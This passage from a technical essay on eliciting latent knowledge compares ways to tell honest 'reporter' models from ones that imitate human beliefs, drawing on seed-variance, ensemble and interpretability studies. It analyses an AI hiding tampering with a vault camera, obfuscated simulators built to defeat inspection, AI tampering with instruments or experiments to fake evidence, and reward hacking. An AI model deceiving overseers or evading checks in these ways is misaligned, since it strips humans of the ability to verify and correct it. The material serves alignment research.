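On the first three kinds, accuracy varied widely with the classifier's random starting weights and the order of the training data. On the last two, nearly every copy was wrong nearly every time, so their answers agreed almost completely. Even where the copies differed, none was reliably right. The best copy scored only 66% on swapped subjects and objects, while guessing scores 50% on HANS.

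Some earlier experiments that McCoy and colleagues review are closer to the reporter problem, because their training data deliberately left out certain cases. In one, 50 networks all scored above 99% on familiar tests, but their scores on one new test ranged from almost 0% to over 90%. In another, two different rules fitted the training set. Some types of network learned the same rule in every run, while others learned different rules in different runs. In a third, only a few of 5,000 networks managed to combine what they had learned in new ways. Similarly, retraining could produce a mix of reporters for some architectures but not others, and the honest ones could be rare.

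*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later finding that, among the 100 copies of BERT, those that had learned some syntax and those that relied on shared words lay in separate loss basins. Applying dropout to a copy that relied on shared words would therefore probably not have produced one that used syntax.

### Underspecified training

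*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on familiar data. The paper distinguishes this from a conflict between the training data and the intended behaviour. Predictable label errors create such a conflict for reporters. Retrained copies should all share the same fault when there is a conflict, but they may differ when training is underspecified, as it is for reporters trained on error-free labels.

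One of their medical examples is a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They fine-tuned it ten times from different random starting weights and tested it on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data. Accuracy varied more among the ten networks on these pictures than on the ordinary test set. The new-camera set was much smaller (287 pictures against 3,712), but a statistical test suggested that the smaller size did not explain the difference. Two of the networks had nearly identical calibration (the match between a network's confidence and how often it is right) on the four familiar types of camera, but their calibration clearly differed on the new one.

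D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT five times with different seeds and fine-tuned each version 20 times to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All 100 models were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate, but they differed much more in how far they relied on gender stereotypes about jobs. The correlation between a model's gender associations and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, and test accuracy hardly predicted it. Models from the same pretraining run tended to resemble each other, so pretraining partly determined how much they stereotyped.

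They also analysed a simple network whose first layer keeps its random starting weights. A small shift in the inputs, chosen to harm one such network, can triple its error while barely affecting an equally accurate network with different random weights. The SmartVault's search could similarly find plans that exploit one reporter's peculiarities. A second reporter would expose those plans if it had different peculiarities.

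### Reward models under optimisation

Reward models are a practical test of this idea. A reward model learns from human preferences to score a language model's outputs, and developers then optimise the language model for high scores. Like the vault's search, this optimisation tends to find outputs that the reward model wrongly rates highly.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The pretraining seed changed both the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times per task with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for every size and task. Within each group of 25, the standard deviation of test accuracy was at most 1.2 percentage points.

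The reward models differed more when they chose among a language model's outputs. Given 16 candidate summaries or assistant replies, two reward models from different pretraining runs picked different winners more than half the time. When one reward model picked a winner, others from the same pretraining run scored that winner higher than models from different runs did, which suggests that they shared more of its errors. Training a language model to get high scores for its summaries reduced agreement further, especially between reward models from different pretraining runs.

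Combining five reward models helped more when their pretraining seeds differed. On summaries of Reddit posts, outputs chosen by a single large reward model beat those of the original language model 85.3% of the time. Averaging the scores of five reward models raised this to 87.3% when their fine-tuning seeds differed and 90% when their pretraining seeds differed. A larger reward model trained on the same preferences judged the outputs, so it may have shared some of the smaller models' errors. A language model not trained on those preferences also favoured the ensembles' outputs.

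Some errors survived in every ensemble. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to maximize the average score from five reward models, about 50% of its replies were written as lists, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the goal was quality, and became shorter and included fewer numbers when the goal was factual accuracy. Only three of the five reward models produced the rise in lists when used individually, so checking for disagreement might have caught it. But all five shifted summary length in the same direction. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles are good at showing uncertainty near a decision boundary, but that far from the training data the members can all extrapolate in the same wrong way.

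*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that adding reward models to an ensemble brings the combined score closer to the true reward if their errors average out. It also proves that if the models share a bias, the combined score converges to a biased average, and training produces the language model that best satisfies that average.

### Random seeds in recent language models

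Recent evidence on seeds is thinner, partly because fine-tuning a large model is so expensive that researchers rarely repeat it, as *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), still lists as an open question how much a model's generalisation depends on its random starting weights.

The largest recent differences come from pretraining. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) fine-tuned models from seven pretraining seeds 14 times each. Every model from a good seed scored at least 0.31 on the paper's measure of generalisation, while none from a bad seed scored above 0.10. Only borderline seeds gave mixed results. In a larger test with 43 pretraining seeds and ten fine-tuning runs per seed, the pretraining seed accounted for 73.6% of the variance. Matching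 the models on pretraining loss did not remove these differences.

If reporters behave this way, training many reporters on one predictor is less likely to produce a direct translator than training a few reporters across many predictors. Suppose that almost every training run yields a direct translator on 20% of predictors, and none does on the other 80%. A thousand runs on one predictor then have about a 20% chance of producing a direct translator, while one run on each of ten predictors has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

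The fine-tuning seed can also change a model's behaviour. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned groups of five models on the same data with the same settings. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model's harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across seeds, although part of that spread came from randomness in generating the answers. Every fine-tuned model was more harmful than the model it started from, so the seed affected the size of the change but not its direction.

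*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model misbehave much more widely. Only 2 of 12 open models showed it consistently across seeds. This count doesn't distinguish models that showed it with only some seeds from models that never showed it.

Other measurements vary little between seeds. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 on a range of tasks with three different seeds, though its score on a grammar test varied more, by 1.6 points. Averages can hide large differences on particular inputs, as they did for the copies of BERT, and three seeds would probably miss a rare outcome.

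Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-word probabilities of language models trained with different seeds. The models became more alike early in training, then diverged sharply. Later they slowly converged again, faster in larger models and not at all in the smaller ones. They also converged less on rare words than on common ones. A larger predictor might therefore give reporters that differ less on familiar cases, with more room for disagreement on unusual ones.

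### Wrong answers in common

Models from different developers make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 349 language models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one leaderboard and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% of the time on the second. If models picked wrong answers at random, the rates would be 13% and 33%.

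Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common, but so did more accurate models from different companies with different architectures. On the second leaderboard, the paper's regression predicts 60% agreement on errors for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and about 74% for two models one standard deviation more accurate. Kim and colleagues report that *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, using a measure that takes account of the models' probabilities. That paper links similarity to two problems with using models to oversee other models: judges favour models that resemble them, and a strong model learns less from a weaker supervisor that is similar to it.

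Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this pattern, because two accurate models would both be marked wrong for giving the true answer. Two direct translators would likewise share "errors" wherever the human labels were wrong.

A shared mistake can also outvote a correct answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, below the 90.5% of the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, which is some reason to look at dissenting answers. But with several options and 15 models, at least one model will often be right by luck.

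### Models that simulate people

In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) tested disagreement more directly, using models that imitate humans. He asked six language models from four families to answer 60 survey questions as a randomly chosen person from each of 12 countries would. He compared their average estimates with real survey results and counted an estimate as invalid if it was clearly off by more than ten percentage points. Some estimates were of a level, such as the share of Germans who choose an option, and others were of a contrast, such as the difference between Germany and Japan.

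Disagreement among the six models predicted invalid contrasts better than invalid levels. The AUC, the chance that an invalid estimate shows more disagreement than a valid one, was 0.87 for contrasts and 0.71 for levels (guessing would give 0.5). Zerhoudi attributes the difference to shared error. The six models shared 58% of the variance in their errors, and 65% of this shared part was the same in every country. If all the models overstate support for a policy by 15 points in both Germany and Japan, the error cancels out when the two countries are compared. The remaining errors are more often specific to one model, so disagreement can reveal them.

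To test this explanation, Zerhoudi used real answers from seven countries to estimate the shared error on each question, then subtracted it from the models' estimates for the other five countries. The average error on levels fell from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points. Disagreement did not change, because the correction moved all six models' estimates by the same amount.

Low disagreement was still weak evidence that an estimate was right. Setting aside the 20% of contrasts with the most disagreement reduced the invalid share only from 63.7% to 54.8%, among contrasts that the survey data could show to be valid or invalid.

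Asking reporters about contrasts would help if they shared a constant error, such as always overstating the chance that the diamond is present by five points. But a human simulator's error on hidden tampering is not constant. Suppose several simulators each give a 99% chance that the diamond is there, both under a safe plan and under a tampered plan with the same footage. They agree perfectly that the plans don't differ, when the true difference is 100 points, so taking the contrast removes none of the important error. Zerhoudi's correction would not help either, because it needs reliable human answers from similar cases.

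### Probes on fifteen models

Models could give the same wrong answer but represent the facts differently inside. If so, reporters that read their internal states might disagree in more useful ways. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested this possibility with 15 open models from five families, ranging from 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. They gave the models true and false claims from five datasets and compared each model's yes-or-no answers with those of a linear probe trained on its internal activity.

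Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares of false claims that two readers (probes or models) wrongly accept, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. The share that both accept is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)].

The first term is the overlap if the errors were independent, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. After Gorbett and colleagues matched how often models and probes labelled claims true, pairs of models both labelled 13.3% of false claims true, compared with 9.1% for pairs of probes. Most of the improvement came from the probes' greater accuracy, since the first term fell from 9.3 to 5.4 percentage points while the second barely changed, from 4.0 to 3.7. The correlation was 0.28 for probes and 0.25 for the models' answers. Wrong labels probably don't explain the probes' correlation, which was higher, at 0.36, on a dataset of carefully checked statements.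 Disagreement between two probes exposed only about two-fifths of the more accurate probe's errors.

The formula also shows that disagreement exposes fewer errors when reporters fail on the same cases. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, a robber visibly takes the diamond in 490, and someone takes it and fakes the footage in 10. The claim "the diamond is still there" is false in these 500 cases, and a human simulator wrongly accepts it in 10 of them, or 2%. If a second reporter had the same error rate but made independent errors, disagreement would expose 98% of the first reporter's errors. If their errors had a correlation of 0.28, it would expose about 71%. Two human simulators make the same errors, a correlation of 1, so disagreement would expose none.

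Gorbett and colleagues propose a check that finds some shared errors without labels. If two readers both accept "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", each must be wrong about one of them. But a reader that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one passes the check. Probes trained on both claims often made this kind of error, and a human simulator would too. When tampering is hidden, it would answer "yes" to "Is the diamond there?" and "no" to "Is the diamond gone?"

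They also trained a classifier to find false claims among those that two probes both accepted. Its AUC was 0.82 on claims from a familiar dataset but only 0.64 to 0.66 on new datasets. Using both models' activity worked no better than using the better model's alone, so the detectable signs of a shared error were present in a single model.

### Which sources of variation help

The obvious way to collect reporters is to train many question-answering heads on one predictor with one set of human labels. These heads share their training data, input representation and, unless the developer varies the architecture or training method, most of their inductive bias, so they may all become human simulators. Changing the heads' seeds introduces less variation than changing fine-tuning seeds, because the predictor's weights stay fixed.

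The copies of BERT show that fine-tuning seeds alone can produce large differences. McCoy and colleagues think this happened because training could reach many solutions about equally easily. For passive sentences, nearly every run learned the shortcut, so the seed hardly mattered. Seeds should therefore separate reporters only if the direct translator and the human simulator are both reasonably easy to learn.

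It doesn't seem to matter much whether a developer varies the starting weights or the data order. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained models with 300 million parameters and found that varying either one alone gave most of the benefit of an ensemble, with data order helping slightly more. In the study of pretraining seeds, good generalisation depended on the combination of the two. Starting weights that did well with one data order did no better than average with others.

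Training reporters on different examples from the same source also did little to make their errors less correlated. When Gorbett and colleagues trained the two probes in each pair on separate halves of the data, the correlation between the probes' errors fell by 0.04 for one type of probe and did not fall for the other.

Changing the pretraining seed has worked best so far, both for reward models and in the 2026 study. For reporters, this means training several predictors, running the same action sequence through each and comparing the reporters' answers. This takes much more compute than training extra heads. A developer can also vary the pretraining objective. Ma and colleagues compared image models trained with captions, with images alone or with category labels, and found that they could represent the same picture quite differently.

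Different representations don't guarantee different errors. When Gorbett and colleagues paired probes on models from different families instead of the same family, the correlation between errors fell from 0.36 to 0.26 for one type of probe. But the share of false claims that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and for the other type of probe that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Using different predictors also doesn't change the human labels. If imitating the labellers is the easiest way to fit those labels on every predictor, the reporters will still agree that the diamond is there.

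## Deciding which reporter imitates the human

When one reporter answers "the diamond is there" and another answers "the diamond is gone", a developer has to decide which to believe. The labels don't help, because both reporters fit them. The developer can instead apply a rule to the answers, compare answers across related cases, check what happened, or examine how each reporter works.

Suppose a stronger AI proposes 1,000 plans, all with reassuring footage. In 980 of them the diamond is safe, and in the other 20 someone takes it and fakes the footage.

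### Believing any alarm

The simplest rule is to train many varied reporting heads and treat a plan as problematic if even one of them reports tampering. Christiano and colleagues say they would do this if they had to cope with these risks at short notice.

They reason that a reporter is more likely to miss a problem than to raise a false alarm. A head that does well on the labelled cases and badly elsewhere is probably doing something like human simulation, and a human simulator fails by reporting that all is well. Imitation doesn't explain an alarm that no human would have raised, so they would trust the report of the head that raises it, even if all the others disagree.

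The rule needs only one head to detect each problem, so a developer can try many penalties, architectures and optimisers without worrying that one of them accidentally favours the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues would also vary the labels, using labellers who are likely to make different mistakes and a small amount of extremely carefully labelled data.

They warn that the argument fails if any head is optimised to give alarming answers, or to be diverse for diversity's sake, because the training then explains the alarm. The any-alarm rule therefore conflicts with forcing heads to disagree, which may help to produce a translator but also produces heads that disagree arbitrarily. A developer could still use those heads to find cases worth checking, and apply the any-alarm rule only to the other heads.

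The rule also produces more false alarms as heads are added. If each head flags 1% of normal cases, independently of the others, 10 heads together flag 9.6% (1 − 0.99¹⁰) and 100 heads flag 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The table shows the average results of three rules on the 1,000 plans. A direct translator is assumed to catch all 20 tampered plans. Human simulators flag tampered plans only by accident, as often as they flag normal ones.

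| Rule | Heads | Normal plans flagged (of 980) | Tampered plans flagged (of 20), one head a translator | Tampered plans flagged (of 20), all heads simulators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any alarm | 10 | 94 | 20 | 2 |
| Any alarm | 100 | 621 | 20 | 13 |
| At least two alarms | 10 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| At least two alarms | 100 | 259 | 13 | 5 |
| Majority | 10 or 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With one translator among 10 heads, the any-alarm rule flags 114 plans, of which 20 (18%) involve tampering. With one translator among 100 heads, it flags 641 plans, of which only 3% involve tampering. Requiring two alarms removes many of the false alarms, but it also ignores any alarm that only the translator raises.

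In the last column, a hundred simulators together flag 13 of the 20 tampered plans, but they flag normal plans just as often. A developer who looked only at the tampered plans could easily mistake this for a respectable detection rate.

Independent errors are close to the worst case for false alarms. If all the heads flagged the same dim or blurry scenes, the any-alarm rule would flag about 10 normal plans, however many heads there were. Heads that learn from the same labels probably share many errors, so with 10 real heads the rule might flag between 10 and 94 normal plans.

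A developer could also make each head stricter about raising an alarm. To keep the combined false alarm rate at 1% with 100 independent heads, each head can raise a false alarm on only about 0.01% of normal cases. Confirming a rate that low for one head takes about 30,000 verified safe cases with no false alarms. The stricter setting might also prevent a translator from raising an alarm when it assigned only a moderate probability to tampering.

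False alarms matter less if the vault can choose another plan. If the 100 heads include a translator, 359 normal plans pass and no tampered ones do, which leaves the vault plenty to choose from. If all 100 are simulators, 359 normal plans and 7 tampered ones pass. Rejecting nearly two-thirds of the plans then leaves the share of tampered ones unchanged at 2%.

The any-alarm rule ignores which head raised the alarm, though this could be useful information. Over the 1,000 plans, a simulator would raise about 10 alarms, give or take 3, while a translator with the same false-alarm rate would raise about 30. A head that raises three times as many alarms as each of the others deserves attention, but a head that imitates a very wary observer would also raise more alarms than the others.

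### Majority vote

A majority vote gives one answer per case and produces hardly any false alarms, because independent mistakes rarely affect more than half the heads at once. But it detects hidden tampering only if translators outnumber simulators.

Suppose each training run independently has a 30% chance of producing a translator. Among 11 heads, the chance of at least one translator is 98%, but the chance that most are translators is only 8%. Adding more heads lowers the second chance further, to below 1 in 10,000 with 101 heads.

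The usual argument for voting assumes that each voter is right more often than not and that voters err independently. Neither assumption holds for human simulators when tampering is hidden, because they are all wrong together. Choosing the reporters that agree best with the rest has a similar weakness. Voting makes more sense after another method has removed the simulators, because it can then correct the occasional errors of individual translators.

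### Same footage, different state

A plain human simulator must give the same answer to a question whenever the actions and footage are the same. A developer can therefore test reporters on pairs of predictor states that have the same actions and footage but differ in other ways. Each reporter's score is the share of pairs on which its two answers differ, so the test needs no labels.

Suppose 1,000 states contain the same actions and the same clean footage, and in 20 of them a thief has hacked the camera and taken the diamond. If the developer picks two states at random, the chance that exactly one involves the theft is 2 × 0.02 × 0.98, or 3.9%. A translator's answers therefore differ on 3.9% of pairs, while a simulator's never differ. With only 50 random pairs, there is about a 14% chance that none contains exactly one theft, in which case the translator's answers would never differ either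 and it would look like a simulator.

The Alignment Research Center received several proposals to reward reporters for this kind of variability. Some would reward answers that are hard to predict, and others would reward answers that are sensitive to changes in the predictor's state. The Center's counterexample is a reporter that works out which worlds a human would consider possible after seeing the footage, then picks one of them by using irrelevant details of the state as a random seed. When human simulation is much simpler and faster than translation, simulation with a random seed is too, so training could still favour it.

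In the example, suppose a human who saw the clean footage would put the chance of theft at 2%. The seeded reporter then answers "gone" for a random 2% of the states, so its answers differ on 3.9% of pairs, the same rate as the translator's. But it flags 20 states on average, and 19.6 of them are safe. The score can show that a reporter responds to something besides the actions and footage, but not that it responds to whether a theft occurred.

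A developer could try to expose the seed by making small changes to irrelevant details of the state, which might flip a seeded reporter's answer but should not affect a translator's. The developer would need to know which details are irrelevant, and the reporter could take its seed from a part of the state that the changes don't touch.

Christiano and colleagues suggest another test, which compares a reporter's answers about two worlds with nearly identical actions and footage, where tampering is obvious to a human in one but not in the other. A reporter that describes tampering only in the obvious case is probably a human simulator. A proposal in ARC's review extends this test to a sequence. A robber puts up a fake screen in one second, then in half a second, then in a quarter, until on the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two camera frames. A translator answers almost identically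 about the ninth and tenth attempts, while a human simulator reports a theft in each of the first nine and then reports that the diamond is safe.

This test uses tampering that people can recognise to judge answers about tampering they can't recognise, which makes it more practical than waiting for exact matches. But it works only if small changes in the plan or the state have small effects. ARC objects that the predictor might store its picture of the world as something like a list of sentences, where inserting the word "not" would barely change the state but greatly change the facts it describes. An honest reporter's answers would then also change sharply, and the test would wrongly identify it as imitating the human.

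There may also be no visible version of the tampering to compare with. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* describes an AI that first installs a device to cut the AI's power unless its next 50,000 actions match a code fixed in advance. Changing any one of those actions stops the tampering, so no nearby plan tampers visibly.

Looking at many cases together can also reveal a simulator. Christiano and colleagues imagine a feature of plans that looks harmless, such as repeatedly accessing one location in memory, but helps to corrupt the camera. The predictor gives plans with this feature a 49% chance of tampering, while a human would give them 1%. Both give the vault a 1% chance of stopping the thief. The predictor therefore predicts that the diamond will look safe about half the time. A human who sees the diamond looking safe considers tampering and a successful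 defence equally likely explanations. The simulator therefore gives each of them a probability of about 25% across these plans, but it gives a probability of less than 1% to both happening together, whereas independence would imply about 6%. A translator reports 49% and 1%, without this negative correlation.

This check needs answers about many plans, and both the predictor's and people's estimates of how often the diamond will look safe. A reporter could evade it by adding a slight correlation in the opposite direction. Christiano and colleagues think this could take far less computation than translating honestly if the predictor is very large. They are unsure whether a stronger consistency check would make evasion require too much computation.

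### Comparing reporters with a model of human answers

People can give their opinion on a case of hidden tampering, even though they will be wrong. Unlike the original labels, their answers don't have to be correct, so a developer can collect them, train a separate model to predict them, and measure how closely each reporter matches that model.

A close match with human answers is weak evidence of imitation, because honest reporters also agree with people most of the time. On the 1,000 plans, a translator that made no mistakes would match a perfect model of human answers 98% of the time, and a simulator with 1% random errors would match it 99% of the time. A simulator of an unusually wary observer might match it only 90% of the time, in which case the reporter with the lowest match would be a human simulator.

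ARC's review therefore also considers comparing the reporters' internal workings. A simulator contains a model of how people think, so its activations should help another model predict human behaviour. A small change to its weights might also turn it into a good predictor of people, or its structure might resemble that of a model trained to predict them. These tests require a measure of how well a model predicts people that is separate from how well it answers questions. ARC suggests using questions people are unsure about, or people's estimates of their own uncertainty.

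The counterexample is a deliberately obfuscated human simulator, which computes the same answers in a scrambled form that is very hard to adapt to any other task. ARC points out that many researchers think a strong form of such scrambling, indistinguishability obfuscation, is possible in principle, and that much weaker forms would defeat these proposals. If the scrambled simulator is still simpler and faster than a translator, penalizing reporters for resembling a human model could push training towards it. This seems a more serious problem when the comparison is part of the training loss. Without it, training would put less pressure on reporters to hide their model of people, although their internal workings could still be hard to read.

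Another comparison uses a model given only the information a human has. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, ran this comparison on verbalizers, which are language models that describe another model's internal activity in words. The questions were about simple facts, such as a country's currency. A fine-tuned verbalizer reading the activity of Llama 3.1 8B was right 64% of the time on average. Llama 3.1 8B given only the original text also scored 64%. With Ministral 8B, the score was higher from the text alone (68%) than from the verbalizer (61%).

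They also trained a model to reconstruct the original text from the activity. For most kinds of question, answering from the reconstructed text worked about as well as using the verbalizer. Similarly, a reporter with access to the predictor's state isn't necessarily using the predictor's knowledge, since the state also contains the footage.

When the verbalizer had learned facts that the other model had not, it often based its answers on them. A reporter built from a large language model might similarly draw on what it has learned about hacked cameras. It could then raise alarms where most people would not, without using any of the predictor's information about this camera. Such a reporter would be neither a direct translator nor a simple imitation of a person.

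*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) gives a more hopeful result. It fine-tuned five language models, including Llama 3.1 8B itself, to describe features inside Llama 3.1 8B. The models learned to describe features they had not trained on, and the paper concludes that this ability relies on privileged access to a model's own internals. Some reporters may therefore use more than the visible input. Developers can most easily identify them with questions whose answers the developers know but the visible input doesn't reveal, and they don't have such answers for hidden tampering.

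### Investigating the disputed cases

The most direct way to settle a disagreement is to find out what happened. In active learning, a developer chooses which examples people label instead of picking them at random. Disputed cases are a natural choice, because any correct label contradicts at least one reporter.

Suppose investigators can always establish the truth about any of the 1,000 plans they check. If they check plans at random, they need about 48 investigations on average to find the first tampered one. If they check only plans flagged by at least one of 10 heads, with a translator among them, they need between five and six. With 100 heads they need about 31, because a larger share of the flagged plans are false alarms.

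A few confirmed cases can identify the translator. Suppose exactly one of 10 heads is a translator and the others flag a random 1% of cases. If a head flagged a plan that turns out to involve tampering, the odds that it is the translator rise from 1:9 to 100:9, a probability of about 92%. With 100 heads, one confirmed case raises the probability only to about 50%, but a second raises it to 99%. This calculation requires the heads' mistakes to be independent, but a head that imitates a more thorough human would also catch tampering that investigators can confirm.

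Christiano and colleagues suggest rechecking influential training labels, and disputes can also help choose which ones to recheck. Influence functions estimate how much each training example affects a given answer, so they can identify the examples that most affect a reporter's answers to disputed questions. Rechecking these labels helps only if wrong labels favoured the simulator.

When tampering is hidden, it is hard to establish the truth at all. A developer could install extra sensors that the predictor isn't trained to forecast, and show their readings to the people who answer the questions. ARC objects that a human simulator could predict these readings too, and then report what a human would infer from all the readings together. The AI might discover the sensors in the room, or use the developer's past behaviour to guess where they are.

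Another option is to run an experiment after the event, such as building an X-ray machine to check whether the room is empty. ARC notes that this could fail if the AI has tampered with every instrument that could record the result, or with the equipment that carries out the experiment. In an extreme case, it could fill the room with tiny machines that fake the outcome of almost any test.

If an AI designs the experiment, it could also use the experiment to tamper with the room. To make a safe room look suspicious, it could propose steps that corrupt a working camera and then present the corruption as a discovery. A developer could try counting steps, since real tampering might take fewer steps to reveal than fake evidence takes to create. But ARC supposes that an AI can spend 10*N* + 100 steps on tampering that then takes *N* steps to undo. A 200-step attempt would take 10 steps to undo,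 but a 3,100-step attempt would take 300, which is more than the 200 steps an AI would need to carry out the simpler attempt from scratch. Counting steps could therefore make the most thoroughly tampered room look the safest.

ARC doesn't estimate how likely these failures are. Investigations would probably expose a lot of tampering, especially by weaker systems, but the cases they resolve would underrepresent the best-hidden tampering. A reporter that is right in 50 resolved disputes has shown that it can detect tampering that investigators can confirm. It could still be predicting what investigators would find, in which case it would miss tampering that they can't find.

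Unresolved disputes need a separate category. If investigators record "no evidence of tampering" as "no tampering", they will mark a translator wrong when it correctly reports tampering that they failed to find. Training on those labels would favour the simulator.

### Looking inside the reporters

If two reporters behave identically on everything people can check, the only way left to tell them apart is to examine how they compute their answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) distinguishes behavioural interpretability, which studies only a model's inputs and outputs, from mechanistic interpretability, which also examines its internal activity and parameters. Mechanistic interpretability could help even if a developer has no examples of hidden tampering.

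In 2024, researchers tested this on a small scale with a method called SHIFT. They trained a classifier attached to Pythia-70M, a small language model, to tell professors from nurses using short biographies. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could get every label right by judging either gender or profession. On a balanced set of biographies, its answers matched the person's gender 87% of the time and their profession only 62%.

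To detect this without using the balanced set, they trained sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activity into many features that people can often interpret. They found the 67 features that contributed most to the classifier's answers, looked at what activated each one, and judged that 55 were about gender. Switching those 55 off raised accuracy on profession to 89%. Retraining the classifier on the same one-sided biographies, with the gender features still off, raised it to 93%, as good as training on balanced data.

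The equivalent for reporters would be to list the features behind each reporter's answers and reject the reporter that uses the wrong ones. This requires features that people can interpret and a clear idea of which ones are suspicious. Gender was easy to recognise as irrelevant to profession, but for reporters, someone would have to tell a feature for "the diamond is there" from a feature for "a careful human would conclude that the diamond is there". If both features are active in the same cases among those people can check, looking at what activates them won't tell them apart, which is the same problem as with the reporters themselves.

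Measurement tampering may be an easier case, because a human simulator has to compute what the camera will show. A reporter whose answer about the diamond always depends on the predicted footage would be suspicious. Christiano and colleagues discuss a similar idea, favouring reporters that read parts of the predictor's computation that come before the footage. The predictor may infer the theft of the diamond well before it computes the footage, and a translator could answer at that point.

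In their counterexample, a robber first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and then takes the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. Once the tampering is complete, the predictor may not yet have worked out whether the theft will happen, but it is already clear that no human will believe the diamond was stolen. A dishonest reporter can answer "the diamond is safe" at that point, without reading the final footage. The check can also wrongly flag an honest reporter, which may need information about the camera to say whether the camera is working.

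Another approach is to change the predictor's state and see how the reporter's answers change. In one proposal from ARC's review, researchers make the smallest change that flips a reporter's answer to one question, rerun the later parts of the predictor's computation, and ask people whether the reporter's other answers now make sense. For example, if the reporter now says the diamond is gone, it should also change its answer about what is on the pedestal. ARC's counterexample is a reporter that monitors one fixed part of the state for signs of interference. If it finds any, it treats the change as a coded instruction and describes what a human would expect in the imagined situation. Its answers are then consistent with one another, although none of them comes from the predictor's knowledge.

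These counterexamples show only that a bad reporter could pass the tests. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) provide evidence from actual networks in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* They trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of parentheses. A model could succeed on the training data by checking either that opening and closing parentheses were equal in number or that they were properly nested. Every model was at least 99% accurate on familiar strings. On strings with equal numbers but the wrong order, such as ")(", some models followed the counting rule, others followed the nesting rule, and a few based their answers only on the first symbol.

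They then looked at the models' attention patterns, which show how much weight a transformer gives to each part of its input. Using only familiar strings, they found components that tracked the positions where more parentheses had closed than opened. Models with at least one such component were more likely to follow the nesting rule on the new strings. Attention patterns and related measurements also predicted which rule models held out of the analysis would follow. The equivalent for reporters would be to identify a simulator from its internal activity on ordinary cases, before anyone has found a case of hidden tampering.

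However, the internal sign was a poor guide to what the component did. Replacing all the attention patterns with uniform ones made models with one type of tracking component worse at the nesting rule but models with another type better at it, even though both types had predicted that a model would follow the rule. The same change reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average. Switching off part of a reporter and checking its answers to labelled questions could therefore fail to show that the part matters a great deal when tampering is hidden.

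To find such a sign for reporters, a developer would first need a collection of known translators and known simulators. That is possible with toy predictors, but the sign might not work for a much larger model. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues caution that their tasks had clearly defined rules and that they could train hundreds of models, which may not be possible with real systems.

Establishing what an internal feature means is also hard in general. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) calls it an open problem to show that an internal feature reflects robust alignment rather than a superficial heuristic or setting-specific behaviour. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls for methods to distinguish features that recognise deception from features that carry it out, but adds that a cruder method that flags both could still help catch the harmful ones.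 With reporters, a crude method would produce many false positives, because a translator needs features for fake screens and hacked cameras to report them.

Internal evidence may also fail to convince anyone else. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that convincing evidence of misalignment probably has to rest at least partly on behaviour, for example by showing that malign reasoning inside a model also predicts what the model does. A developer could apply this standard by using an internal sign to rank the reporters by honesty before investigating the disputed cases. If the reporters ranked as honest were the ones that caught the confirmed tampering, the developer would have some reason to trust the sign in disputes that investigators could not resolve. But the developer would be assuming that the sign also works when tampering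 is too well hidden to confirm.

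## What agreement proves, and whether an honest reporter is in the set

A developer who can't tell which of several disagreeing reporters is honest can use only the answers they all share and treat everything else as "don't know". If at least one of the reporters is honest, the shared answers are certain to be honest, even for inputs unlike anything in training.

### The unanimity rule

Consider a set of reporters that each fit the labels and are all asked the same question about the same predictor state. If at least one of them answers as a direct translator would, and they all agree, then their shared answer is the translator's. This doesn't depend on where the input came from or how likely it was, so it holds for hidden tampering as well as familiar scenes.

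The condition applies to each input separately. A set that contains a direct translator meets it for every input, but so does a set of flawed reporters if at least one of them is right about each input.

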